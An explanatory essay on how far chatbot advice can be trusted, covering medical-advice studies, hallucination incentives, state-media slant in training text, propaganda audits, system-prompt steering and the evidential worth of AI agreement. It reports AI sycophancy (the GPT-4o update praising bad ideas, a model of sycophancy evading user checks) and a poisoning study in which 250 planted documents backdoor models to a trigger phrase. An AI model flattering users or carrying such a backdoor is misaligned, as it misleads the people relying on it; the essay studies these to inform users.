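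Two users given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, received opposite advice from GPT-4o. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints their messages. One described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and the chatbot suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. The other said that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and the chatbot told them to get medical help at once. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency between very similar messages. That criticism is only partly fair, because only one user mentioned the sudden onset, which is the detail a doctor would most want to know. But a stiff neck and sensitivity to light are warning signs too, and the chatbot did not ask how the headache began, as a doctor who heard about them would have.

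*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference between a patient's muddled account and a written-up case the "preformulation gap". Doctors try to close it by taking a history, which means asking the patient questions before any examination. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the one doctors finally accepted in 66 cases. If diagnosis depends that much on asking the right questions, an exam that supplies the patient's answers in advance leaves out much of the work of diagnosis.

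The three models in the experiment, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all date from 2024, so the size of the loss is probably out of date. Newer models know more and can ask better questions, but it is less clear whether they do so reliably. *PSEBench* (2026) tests how models sort reports of patient-safety incidents in hospitals, including reports that lack essential facts. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the right verdict most often, but behaved inconsistently when they had to seek out information themselves. Some open models, such as DeepSeek-R1, came close to the mid-tier commercial models on verdicts but did much worse at noticing missing information, with scores as low as 36.5%. The test used incident reports and involved no patients, so it shows only that a model can still be good at judging a complete case without being good at completing one.

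Researchers can't easily settle the matter by having a second model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios, the simulated patients got better results than the real people, and the two groups' results were only weakly correlated across scenarios. This is also a reason for caution about MAI-DxO's 83%, since the gatekeeper in that test answers questions from a complete medical record, which no patient can do. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess the patients independently. According to EconoTimes, it has not announced a start date.

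### Why a wrong answer can sound like a right one

A user who could tell which answers were weak would check those and follow the rest. The obvious clue is how sure the chatbot sounds. One participant in the British experiment explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Confidence is a useful guide to whether an answer is right only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Language models can be well calibrated early in their training. "Why Language Models Hallucinate", a paper from OpenAI, reproduces results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pre-training, the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D closely matched how often each was correct. They matched less well after a later round of training by reward. Users normally see only the written answer, not these internal probabilities.

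In the paper, Kalai and three colleagues give one explanation for why models make things up and another for why they keep doing so after post-training.

The first explanation is based on the idea that writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. A model that knows nothing about people's birthdays would get about half the answers wrong on a true-or-false test where half the dates are correct and half are invented. If it had to write the birthdays itself, it would get nearly all of them wrong, because only one of 365 dates is right for each person. More generally, the paper proves that a pre-trained model's rate of false statements is at least twice its error rate on a true-or-false test of this kind, apart from small corrections.

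Models have trouble with birthdays because birthdays follow no pattern. A model can't work out a stranger's date of birth the way it can learn to spell a word it has never seen. The paper uses the mathematician Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, one should expect a freshly pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. It will rarely get Einstein's wrong, because so many texts mention it. Users can apply this idea roughly by asking how many people are likely to have written a fact down. For example, many web pages explain refinancing, but few give a particular county's recording fee.

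None of this makes false statements inevitable. A program that answered only from a fixed list of known facts, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never make anything up. Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, and the paper's second explanation covers why it often doesn't.

Developers compare models on standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Training a model to do well on these tests teaches it to guess when it is unsure.

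The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, because a wrong answer will cost 9 points. In general, for a target t, the penalty is t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from giving it, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The effect on three kinds of answer looks like this:

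| Chance that the answer is right | Expected points, usual scoring | Expected points, 9-point penalty | Points for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a stranger's birthday) | 0.003 | −8.97 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −3.00 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |

With the usual scoring, the model should answer in all three cases. With the penalty, it should answer only in the last.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that the incentive exists, not how large its effect is. The paper doesn't measure how much of a chatbot's overconfidence comes from optimizing for test scores and how much from other causes, such as raters who like a firm answer. Users also can't fix the problem just by adding the instruction to their prompts. The model that gave three dates for Kalai's birthday had been told to answer only if it knew. That was an open model from 2025, and a current one with web search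 might well look the date up or decline to answer.

### People and AI together

If people can't tell which answers are weak, they will sometimes overrule good ones, and a person with an AI can then be less accurate than the AI alone. In two studies that Bean and colleagues cite, the AI alone did better than doctors, whether or not the doctors had its help. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, physicians with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians without one.

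A calculation with Microsoft's figures shows how easily this can happen. Suppose an AI gets 83% of hard cases right and a doctor gets 36%. Out of 100 such cases, the doctor follows the AI on 80 and keeps their own diagnosis on the other 20, with no particular insight into which 20 to choose. They can expect about 66 right answers on the 80 and 7 on the 20, where the AI would have had between 16 and 17. The total is about 74, which is double what the doctor would have managed alone but nine fewer than the AI.

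To beat 83, the doctor would have to be right more often than the AI in the cases where they overruled it, but wouldn't have to be good on average. A doctor who can see the patient may have information the AI lacks, such as that the patient has stopped taking a medicine, and may be right to overrule it for that reason even with a much worse record. Overruling it because of a general feeling of doubt is harder to defend, at least on cases like those in the test.

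The doctor and AI together did worse than the AI alone, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to let an AI work unsupervised, but better than the doctor alone, which matters to a patient whose doctor would otherwise have worked without AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial in the treatment of joints and autoimmune disease, also reports a gain over working without AI. In the trial, 68 medical students diagnosed a series of cases, and half of the students used a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero.

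This differs sharply from the British result, where people with a chatbot did no better than people without one. The students probably gained because, unlike the public, they knew which findings mattered and could tell whether a suggested disease fitted those findings. Nearly all of them had also used language models before. But the trial was small, and it tested rare diseases, where students have the most to gain from help because they can contribute so little themselves.

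Outside medicine, Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophantic chatbot also made people modestly more accurate. Together these trials suggest that people who get advice from an AI usually end up between their own accuracy and the AI's, though the British experiment is an important exception. How accurate they become seems to depend a good deal on whether they know enough to describe the problem and recognise a good answer. Both studies of doctors show, however, that professional training doesn't guarantee this ability.

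### Decisions without an answer key

All of these percentages come from checking answers against a known result, such as the diagnosis in the record or whether an event happened by the deadline. The models in the British experiment were much worse at deciding what to do about a diagnosis, choosing the right action in only 56.3% of cases. Even that figure depends on three doctors having rewritten the scenarios until they agreed, which made them less ambiguous than real patients' cases. EconoTimes notes that MAI-DxO's simulated cases did not establish whether patients would have received better treatment or recovered.

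People deciding what to do also have to weigh one kind of mistake against another, but a single accuracy figure counts all mistakes equally. Suppose two chatbots each give the right advice to 90 people in 100. One sends ten healthy people to hospital, and the other tells ten seriously ill people to stay at home. Almost everyone would rather consult the first. How many needless trips are worth one caught emergency depends partly on the burden of a trip, which is greater for someone who lives three hours from a hospital or has no insurance.

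In many personal decisions, only a small part has a right answer. A borrower can ask a chatbot to forecast mortgage rates for next June, then check the forecast when June comes. But two borrowers with identical loans and identical forecasts may reasonably decide differently, because one would lie awake worrying that the payment could rise and the other wouldn't. Even a chatbot that forecasts better than professionals can learn this only from the borrower, and no test score measures how well it would then weigh that worry.

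## How training material, developers, outsiders and instructions shape the answers

An answer can be free of errors and still favor one side. A summary of a strike can dwell on the workers' grievances or on the shops that had to close, and both versions would be marked correct against an answer key. Many people can slant a chatbot's answers, including those who write the web pages it learns from, the company that trains it and the business that gives it instructions. Steering is any influence that moves a model's answers in a chosen direction. Some of the influences below are steering, and others are side effects that nobody at the AI company chose.

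### What the training text contains

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model once people have copies, so Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

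Removing the material therefore reduced the new model's improvement over the old one by only about a sixth. This is probably partly because a model that gets better at programming also gets better at finding flaws in programs. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, so the new model presumably kept any hacking knowledge K3 already had. A user could not detect a loss of this size in conversation, because a failed answer looks the same whether the model was never trained on the material or made a mistake. People know about this omission because Moonshot announced it.

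Outsiders also influence the training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced one such influence in six linked studies, five of them about China. They collected articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected for the public, then looked for long matching passages in an open training dataset. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language part and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, the share of matching documents reached 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would have missed most of the copied text.

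The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training a small open model, Llama 2, on different kinds of Chinese writing. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. Training on ordinary Chinese web text also made the model's answers more favourable, but by less. This comparison matters because Chinese-language writing might be more positive about China whoever wrote it.

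The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared answers across languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one asked in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of pairs. For questions that were not about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese version about half the time, as expected by chance. Across 37 countries whose languages are each spoken mostly in that one country, models also tended to give more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free.

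GPT-3.5 is an old model, but Solomon Messing, one of the team, has since repeated the main tests on current ones. Across countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government slant was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, so this correlation alone can't establish the cause. The Llama experiment does show cause and effect, but in a small model whose training may not resemble a commercial chatbot's. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is conclusive, but argue that state media in the training data best explains the results of all six.

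The supply of text is also changing. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked at state media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, in web collections used for training. Outlets under state control supplied 39% of the English-language state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The latest jump in that share came mainly because independent publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages. State media of every kind made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025. In Uyghur, they made up 17.8%, and more than half of that came from state-controlled outlets.

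Someone who reads only one language has almost no way to notice this kind of slant, but a bilingual reader can ask the same question in both languages. If the answers differ in tone, at least one of them is slanted, although the comparison doesn't show which.

### Planted material

Governments wrote most of those articles to influence human readers. People can also write text to influence a model, and planting such text in the training data is called "poisoning". Developers had some reason to think large models were safe from this, because if an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, the amount required would become impractical as the text grew.

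In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models in four sizes. They found that 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of every size, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest models, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. One hundred documents did not reliably work at any size.

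The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever they met a particular phrase. A user who never typed the phrase would see nothing wrong. Making a chatbot recommend a certain lender is a very different task, because the planted documents would have to compete with thousands of honest pages about mortgages. Ordinary text contains nothing that competes with documents about a made-up phrase. The largest models in the experiment had 13 billion parameters (another word for weights), compared with nearly 3 trillion for Kimi K3. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the finding holds for bigger models or more complex behaviour.

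An attacker can get false claims into a chatbot's answers without tampering with its training, by publishing a web page for its search to find. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked chatbots how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te. Microsoft's Copilot repeated a false figure from an article on AmigoNews.net, which belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, took a similar claim from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

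Audits disagree widely about how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises that figure because NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, chose obscure ones, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. Its own test put 13 questions to four chatbots and found that 5% of 416 answers supported the false claim. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) is a much larger audit, covering nearly 90,000 answers from five models to 6,000 questions. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

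Then in October 2026 the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) found a rate of about 70% for both models it tested. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examines only topics with little or no mainstream coverage, which researchers call data voids. One was whether Russia had taken a village named Volnoye. GDI asked Mistral Large, a French model, this question eight times, and its answers ranged from "no evidence" to a flat statement that Russia had taken the village. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim too, but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 48% of Mistral's and 28% of Claude's presented it as true.

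These results are compatible because a planted page competes with many better ones on a well-covered subject, but may be the only page the search returns in a data void. Someone who asks for an overview of the war is therefore unlikely to get a planted claim. The risk is much higher for someone who asks about one village, or about an obscure company whose shares a stranger has recommended.

Planted web content is easier to notice than anything in the training data because chatbots often link to their sources, but a link helps only if the user can recognise a bad source. The British think tank Demos tested older models on claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. The models rejected the claims in 52% of answers and treated them as credible or as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6%, according to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from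 EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). A further 30.9% of answers discussed the topic without telling the user about the organisation's status. The AI summaries above search results may be worse than chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that both rejected state-spread falsehoods most of the time, but the summaries did so less often.

The sources an AI system cites depend on the language of the question as well as on what the model learned in training. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) counted the citations that AI systems gave to a country's own news outlets. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of them when the question was in the national language and 6.0% when it was in English. In the national language, state-controlled outlets got about as many citations as their web traffic would predict, while commercial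 outlets with similar traffic got 0.61 times as many. Much of the tilt toward state-controlled outlets therefore came from commercial outlets being cited less, possibly because commercial publishers more often block AI systems or charge for access.

### How rewarding preferred answers breeds agreement

A chatbot can become too agreeable without outside interference. In one common form of post-training, people compare two replies and choose the better one. The developer trains a second program to predict their choices, then trains the chatbot to produce replies that this program scores highly.

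Suppose a user writes, "I've decided to refinance." Two possible replies are equally clear and accurate, but one opens with the savings and the other with the fees. If slightly more than half of the graders prefer the first, the agreeable reply earns a slightly higher score. Training can turn that small preference into a strong habit. In an idealised version of the process, where the developer rewards high scores but also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, the result is:

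final odds of the agreeable reply = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^k

p is the share of graders who prefer the agreeable reply, and k is how strongly the training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. The table assumes the model starts out equally likely to give either reply.

| Graders who prefer the agreeable reply | Agreeable replies after training, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
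|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

The calculation shows how a model could flatter nearly everyone even if its graders only slightly preferred flattery and none of them wanted that outcome. Real training is more complicated, and developers can add rewards that discourage flattery.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. Some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically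 for sycophancy.

Users noticed because the flattery was extreme. A milder tendency to agree with users is much harder to detect, because a reply that agrees with someone for the wrong reason looks just like one that agrees because they are right.

Developers also shape political answers, sometimes under government pressure. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports that NewsGuard tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten false claims favourable to China, and they failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time. When Messing compared nine current models, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the answers most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. State media in the training text seems to affect answers mostly in the language of that text, so a slant this strong in English probably comes partly from the developer's choices, though a larger share of Chinese training text could also contribute.

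### Standing instructions and owners' views

Retraining a model is slow and expensive, but anyone with access to the system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour in minutes. The best-known examples involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Waight and colleagues cite this admission as an example of direct control over chatbots, the focus of most public concern.

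In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and the company apologised and changed the instructions. The programmer Simon Willison tested Grok 4, a new version released that month, by asking which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. He saw it search for Elon Musk's posts on the subject before answering, but found nothing in its system prompt that told it to do this. His best guess was that the model had learned that Musk owned xAI, and treated his opinion as relevant when asked for its own.

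People caught the May change because Grok raised the subject in conversations where it didn't belong. An instruction that applied only to relevant questions would attract much less attention. For example, if a bank told its chatbot to mention the monthly saving before the fees, every answer about refinancing could look normal. A customer might discover the slant by asking another company's chatbot, but probably wouldn't think to.

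### Memory and personalisation

Stored notes about a user work much like a system prompt that differs for each person. If the notes record that someone distrusts banks, the AI may stress hidden fees when that person asks about refinancing, and the person may take this as independent confirmation of their distrust. A friend who types the same words could get a different emphasis, and neither would know unless they compared replies.

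In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI also wrote that memory had in some cases made the effects of sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. There is much less evidence on how much memory skews ordinary advice than on the effects of training data or web search. Users can test for this by turning memory off and asking again in a new chat. Because replies also vary by chance, they would need to ask several times with memory on and several times with it off before drawing conclusions from a difference.

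### What slanted answers do to readers

A slant matters to a decision only if it changes what the reader thinks or does. Three research groups measured such changes, and the sizes they found differ mainly because they tested different kinds of slant.

The sociologist Daniel Karell and three colleagues studied the mildest of these influences. In their study, described in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two little-known events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's version and others a summary GPT-4o had written in response to a neutral request. They then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average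 was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after the chatbot's summary.

A tenth of a point is small, and Karell expects that accounts of famous events would have had no effect, because readers already hold firm views about them. Other participants read versions that GPT-4o had been told to write with a liberal or conservative slant. The liberal version shifted the opinions of readers of all political leanings, while the conservative version mainly affected readers who were already conservative. All the summaries were factually accurate, so readers could not have protected themselves by checking the facts.

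In a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, researchers deliberately made an AI writing assistant one-sided. More than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. For some of them, the assistant suggested how to finish their sentences, always in favour of one side. Afterwards, these people's views were almost half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than the views of people who wrote without it. The difference also appeared among participants who had accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes did not reduce its influence.

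This result seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which people apparently discounted a chatbot's flattery. Perhaps people can discount a slant they notice, and agreement with an opinion they have just stated is easier to notice than a suggestion that appears halfway through their own sentence. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete study, now writes down his own thoughts before he uses an AI.

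The study with the largest effect was also the smallest. Researchers at the University of California San Diego asked 70 people to read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the original reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, not "32% more likely" as the university's announcement puts it. The researchers had chosen examples in which the summary drastically changed the tone, such as from negative to positive. In their wider test, summaries changed the sentiment of the original in 26.5% of cases. Even if all of those changes affected buyers as strongly as the chosen examples did, the average effect would be between 8 and 9 percentage points, assuming the other summaries had no effect. Most of the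 models in the study were small, and some were old.

All three experiments recorded what people said soon after reading or writing, and none followed a real purchase, vote or medical decision. Naaman argues that small shifts can still matter in a close election, because a biased model reaches so many people. That is plausible, but the shift would have to last until election day without being canceled out by competing influences.

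### Whether a neutral answer exists

These slants are hard to measure as distances from a neutral answer, because people may disagree about what is neutral. Karell's comparison used Wikipedia as its baseline, but an editor of a conservative magazine might not accept Wikipedia as neutral. The gap of a tenth of a point shows that the two sources affect readers differently, but it cannot show which of them is slanted.

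There is a good argument that no answer to a contested question is neutral, because every answer includes some facts, leaves out others and puts something first. One example is whether Crimea belongs to Russia or Ukraine. Li and colleagues note that Russian media stress who controls territory on the ground, while Ukrainian media stress the borders that other countries recognise. An answer can mention both, but one has to come first, and the choice of verb also matters because "annexed" and "joined" suggest different conclusions.

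Anyone who measures neutrality has to make similar choices. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a ranking from the Estonian Language Institute, which the Estonian government sponsors. The ranking scores models on how well they avoid taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its "strategic narratives". Estonia has strong reasons to want such a test, but a Russian official would design a very different one.

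A counterargument is that answers can be more or less fair even if none is perfectly neutral. Whether Russian troops held Volnoye in August 2026 is a question of fact, and an answer that attributes the claim to its source is better than one that presents it as settled. On questions of value, a user can check whether the chatbot applies the same standards to both sides. For example, they could ask for the best case for rent control and, in a separate chat, the best case against it, then compare the strength of the evidence and the number of caveats in each.

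Fairness in this sense does not mean giving every claim equal space. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found some answers that cited Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which makes a false story seem more credible than it is. The case against neutrality is therefore strongest for disputes about values, where several answers may be fair and none is the neutral one, and weak for disputes about facts, where trying to please both sides can make the answer worse.

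A developer can't avoid slant just by leaving the model alone, because an unsteered model leans towards the views of whoever published the most text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, gives this as a reason for filtering Russian state propaganda out of the training data. Russian law effectively forbids people to publish certain views on LGBT rights, so Russian web text on the subject mostly reflects the state's position, whatever Russians privately think. Filtering may therefore bring the training text closer to what people would have written freely. But it also lets the developers decide what counts as propaganda, and they could remove honest opinions too.

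Much other steering is easier to defend, such as rewarding a model for correct arithmetic or telling it to look up a child's medicine dose. Constantin reports that further training cut the share of false claims on Moonshot's own test from 23.4% for Kimi K3 to 8.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But well-intended steering can still produce bad results. Google had to suspend Gemini's generation of pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones.

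A useful test of any steering is whether users would still want it if they knew about it. A borrower would probably be pleased to learn that a developer had trained a chatbot to mention fees, and annoyed to learn that a lender had instructed it to play them down. Either answer could look reasonable, so the borrower can apply this test only if the company discloses what it did or an outsider finds out.

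## What an AI's agreement is worth as evidence

A borrower often can't find out who has influenced a chatbot's answer, but can still use probability theory to work out how much the answer should change their mind. The result is very different depending on whether the answer agrees with them.

### A yes that may be an echo

Suppose the borrower is 60% sure that refinancing will save them money before they sell the house, and asks an assistant whose answer doesn't depend on the borrower's opinion. The assistant says yes 80% of the time when refinancing will save money and 20% of the time when it won't. The likelihood ratio measures an answer's worth as evidence. It is the probability of the answer if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a yes from this assistant, the ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4.

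To apply it, the borrower turns 60% into odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and multiplies by 4. The result is 6 to 1, or about 86%. A no has a likelihood ratio of 20 divided by 80, or a quarter, and takes the borrower down to about 27%. (This is Bayes' rule, and researchers call someone who always revises their beliefs this way a Bayesian.)

Now suppose the assistant echoes the borrower's opinion 60% of the time, whatever the truth, and otherwise answers as before. The borrower has said they are leaning towards refinancing, so an echo is always a yes. If the claim is true, the chance of a yes is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.92. If it is false, the chance is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.68. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.35, so a yes raises the borrower's confidence in the claim from 60% to 67%.

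The assistant can say no only when it isn't echoing. The probability of a no is 0.08 if the claim is true and 0.32 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is still a quarter, and a no still lowers the borrower's confidence in the claim to 27%.

| How often the assistant echoes | Confidence after a yes | Confidence after a no | Chance of hearing a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86% | 27% | 44% |
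| 30% | 75% | 27% | 31% |
| 60% | 67% | 27% | 18% |
| 90% | 62% | 27% | 4% |

When an assistant often echoes its users' views, its agreement loses most of its value as evidence. Its disagreement becomes rare but is still as informative as before. Measured rates of yielding to users vary widely between models and tests, so users can't simply look up the rate for their own chatbot. Users who expect a steady slant can allow for it, as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, but knowing how often a chatbot echoes its users wouldn't recover the lost information, because an echoed yes looks exactly like an honest one.

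An AI's "no" is weaker evidence if something unrelated to the truth can produce it. If a company worried about lawsuits instructs its chatbot to advise against nearly everything, a "no" from that chatbot is very weak evidence that an idea is bad.

People whose AI assistant tends to echo their views most need to check the answers that agree with them. Many presumably look harder at answers that surprise them instead. This can be reasonable. For example, an employee who will be blamed only for departing from the usual practice has good reason to check advice to depart from it. But Cheng and Reshidi (2026) show mathematically in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* that this habit could itself make sycophancy advantageous, even if nobody ever rewards agreement.

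In one model, a user has a rough estimate of something, such as the value of a house, and doesn't know how reliable the AI is on that subject. The company wants the AI to look as reliable as advertised. A more reliable AI can put more weight on its own evidence and less on the user's estimate, so its answers tend to be farther from that estimate. If users check all answers equally often, a company with a less reliable AI therefore does best by having it give answers farther from the user's estimate than its evidence supports. But if users check surprising answers often enough relative to other answers, the company does best by moving some answers back towards the user's estimate, where users are less likely to check them and discover the AI's weakness.

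This result concerns when exaggeration would be profitable, and it isn't evidence that any company exaggerates. It still qualifies the table, because where exaggeration is profitable, a surprising answer deserves somewhat less weight too.

### Asking again, and asking other chatbots

A borrower who gets a yes may ask again. If the assistants never echo and their errors are unrelated, each yes multiplies the odds by 4, and two yeses justify 96% confidence. With the assistant that echoes 60% of the time, two yeses justify 73% confidence if each answer has an independent 60% chance of being an echo. If the assistant either always echoes on this question or never does, they justify only 68%, one point more than a single yes.

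Even when a model isn't echoing the user, repeating a question removes only the errors that vary by chance. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected by putting each question to a model 50 times. On hard multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the tests. Its most frequent answer was right 52% of the time when it was this consistent, compared with 48% overall, so the likelihood ratio for consistency as evidence of a right answer was about 1.2. Some of the consistency depended on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in every order on only 56% of the questions.

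GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a few of the questions probably had faulty answer keys. In a small check on newer Claude models, Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time when it was consistent, compared with 20% for the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. Consistency is evidently much better evidence of a correct answer in some models than in others, and users can't easily tell how much it means in theirs.

Asking a different company's chatbot ought to work better, since it has different weights and a different developer. How much better depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

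shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose two assistants each accept 20% of false claims, as the borrower's did before any echoing. If their errors are unrelated, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' written verdicts, this doubles to 8%. If the models' correct verdicts are correlated to the same degree, a second yes raises the borrower's confidence from 86% to about 93% instead of 96%, which is still a worthwhile gain.

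In measurements of 15 open models, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false in the worst case. In tests that read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, choosing models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. By one method, the correlation between models fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. By another method, shared errors rose slightly. Each model's own error rate mattered at least as much as its developer.

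The shortfall grows as people add more chatbots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A standard formula converts a group of k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

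Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 count as 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind would not raise this above about 2.6. Rewording the question made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94. By the same measure, panels of ten people counted as four to six votes.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, Kohli calculates, the figure would have been 99.99%. The majority was right 72% of the time overall, so learning that it was unanimous multiplied the odds in its favour by a little under 4. One yes from an assistant that never echoes does the same for the borrower. (Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of the items were ambiguous, so a few of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings.)

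Better models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong option more often than they would by chance, and that the overlap is larger for more accurate models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading ones of last June. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models, although 17 is a small number to draw conclusions from. None of the 67 answers to those problems was correct, so no method of choosing among them could have helped. But when models all fail on an open-ended problem, their wrong answers may still differ, which would at least warn the user.

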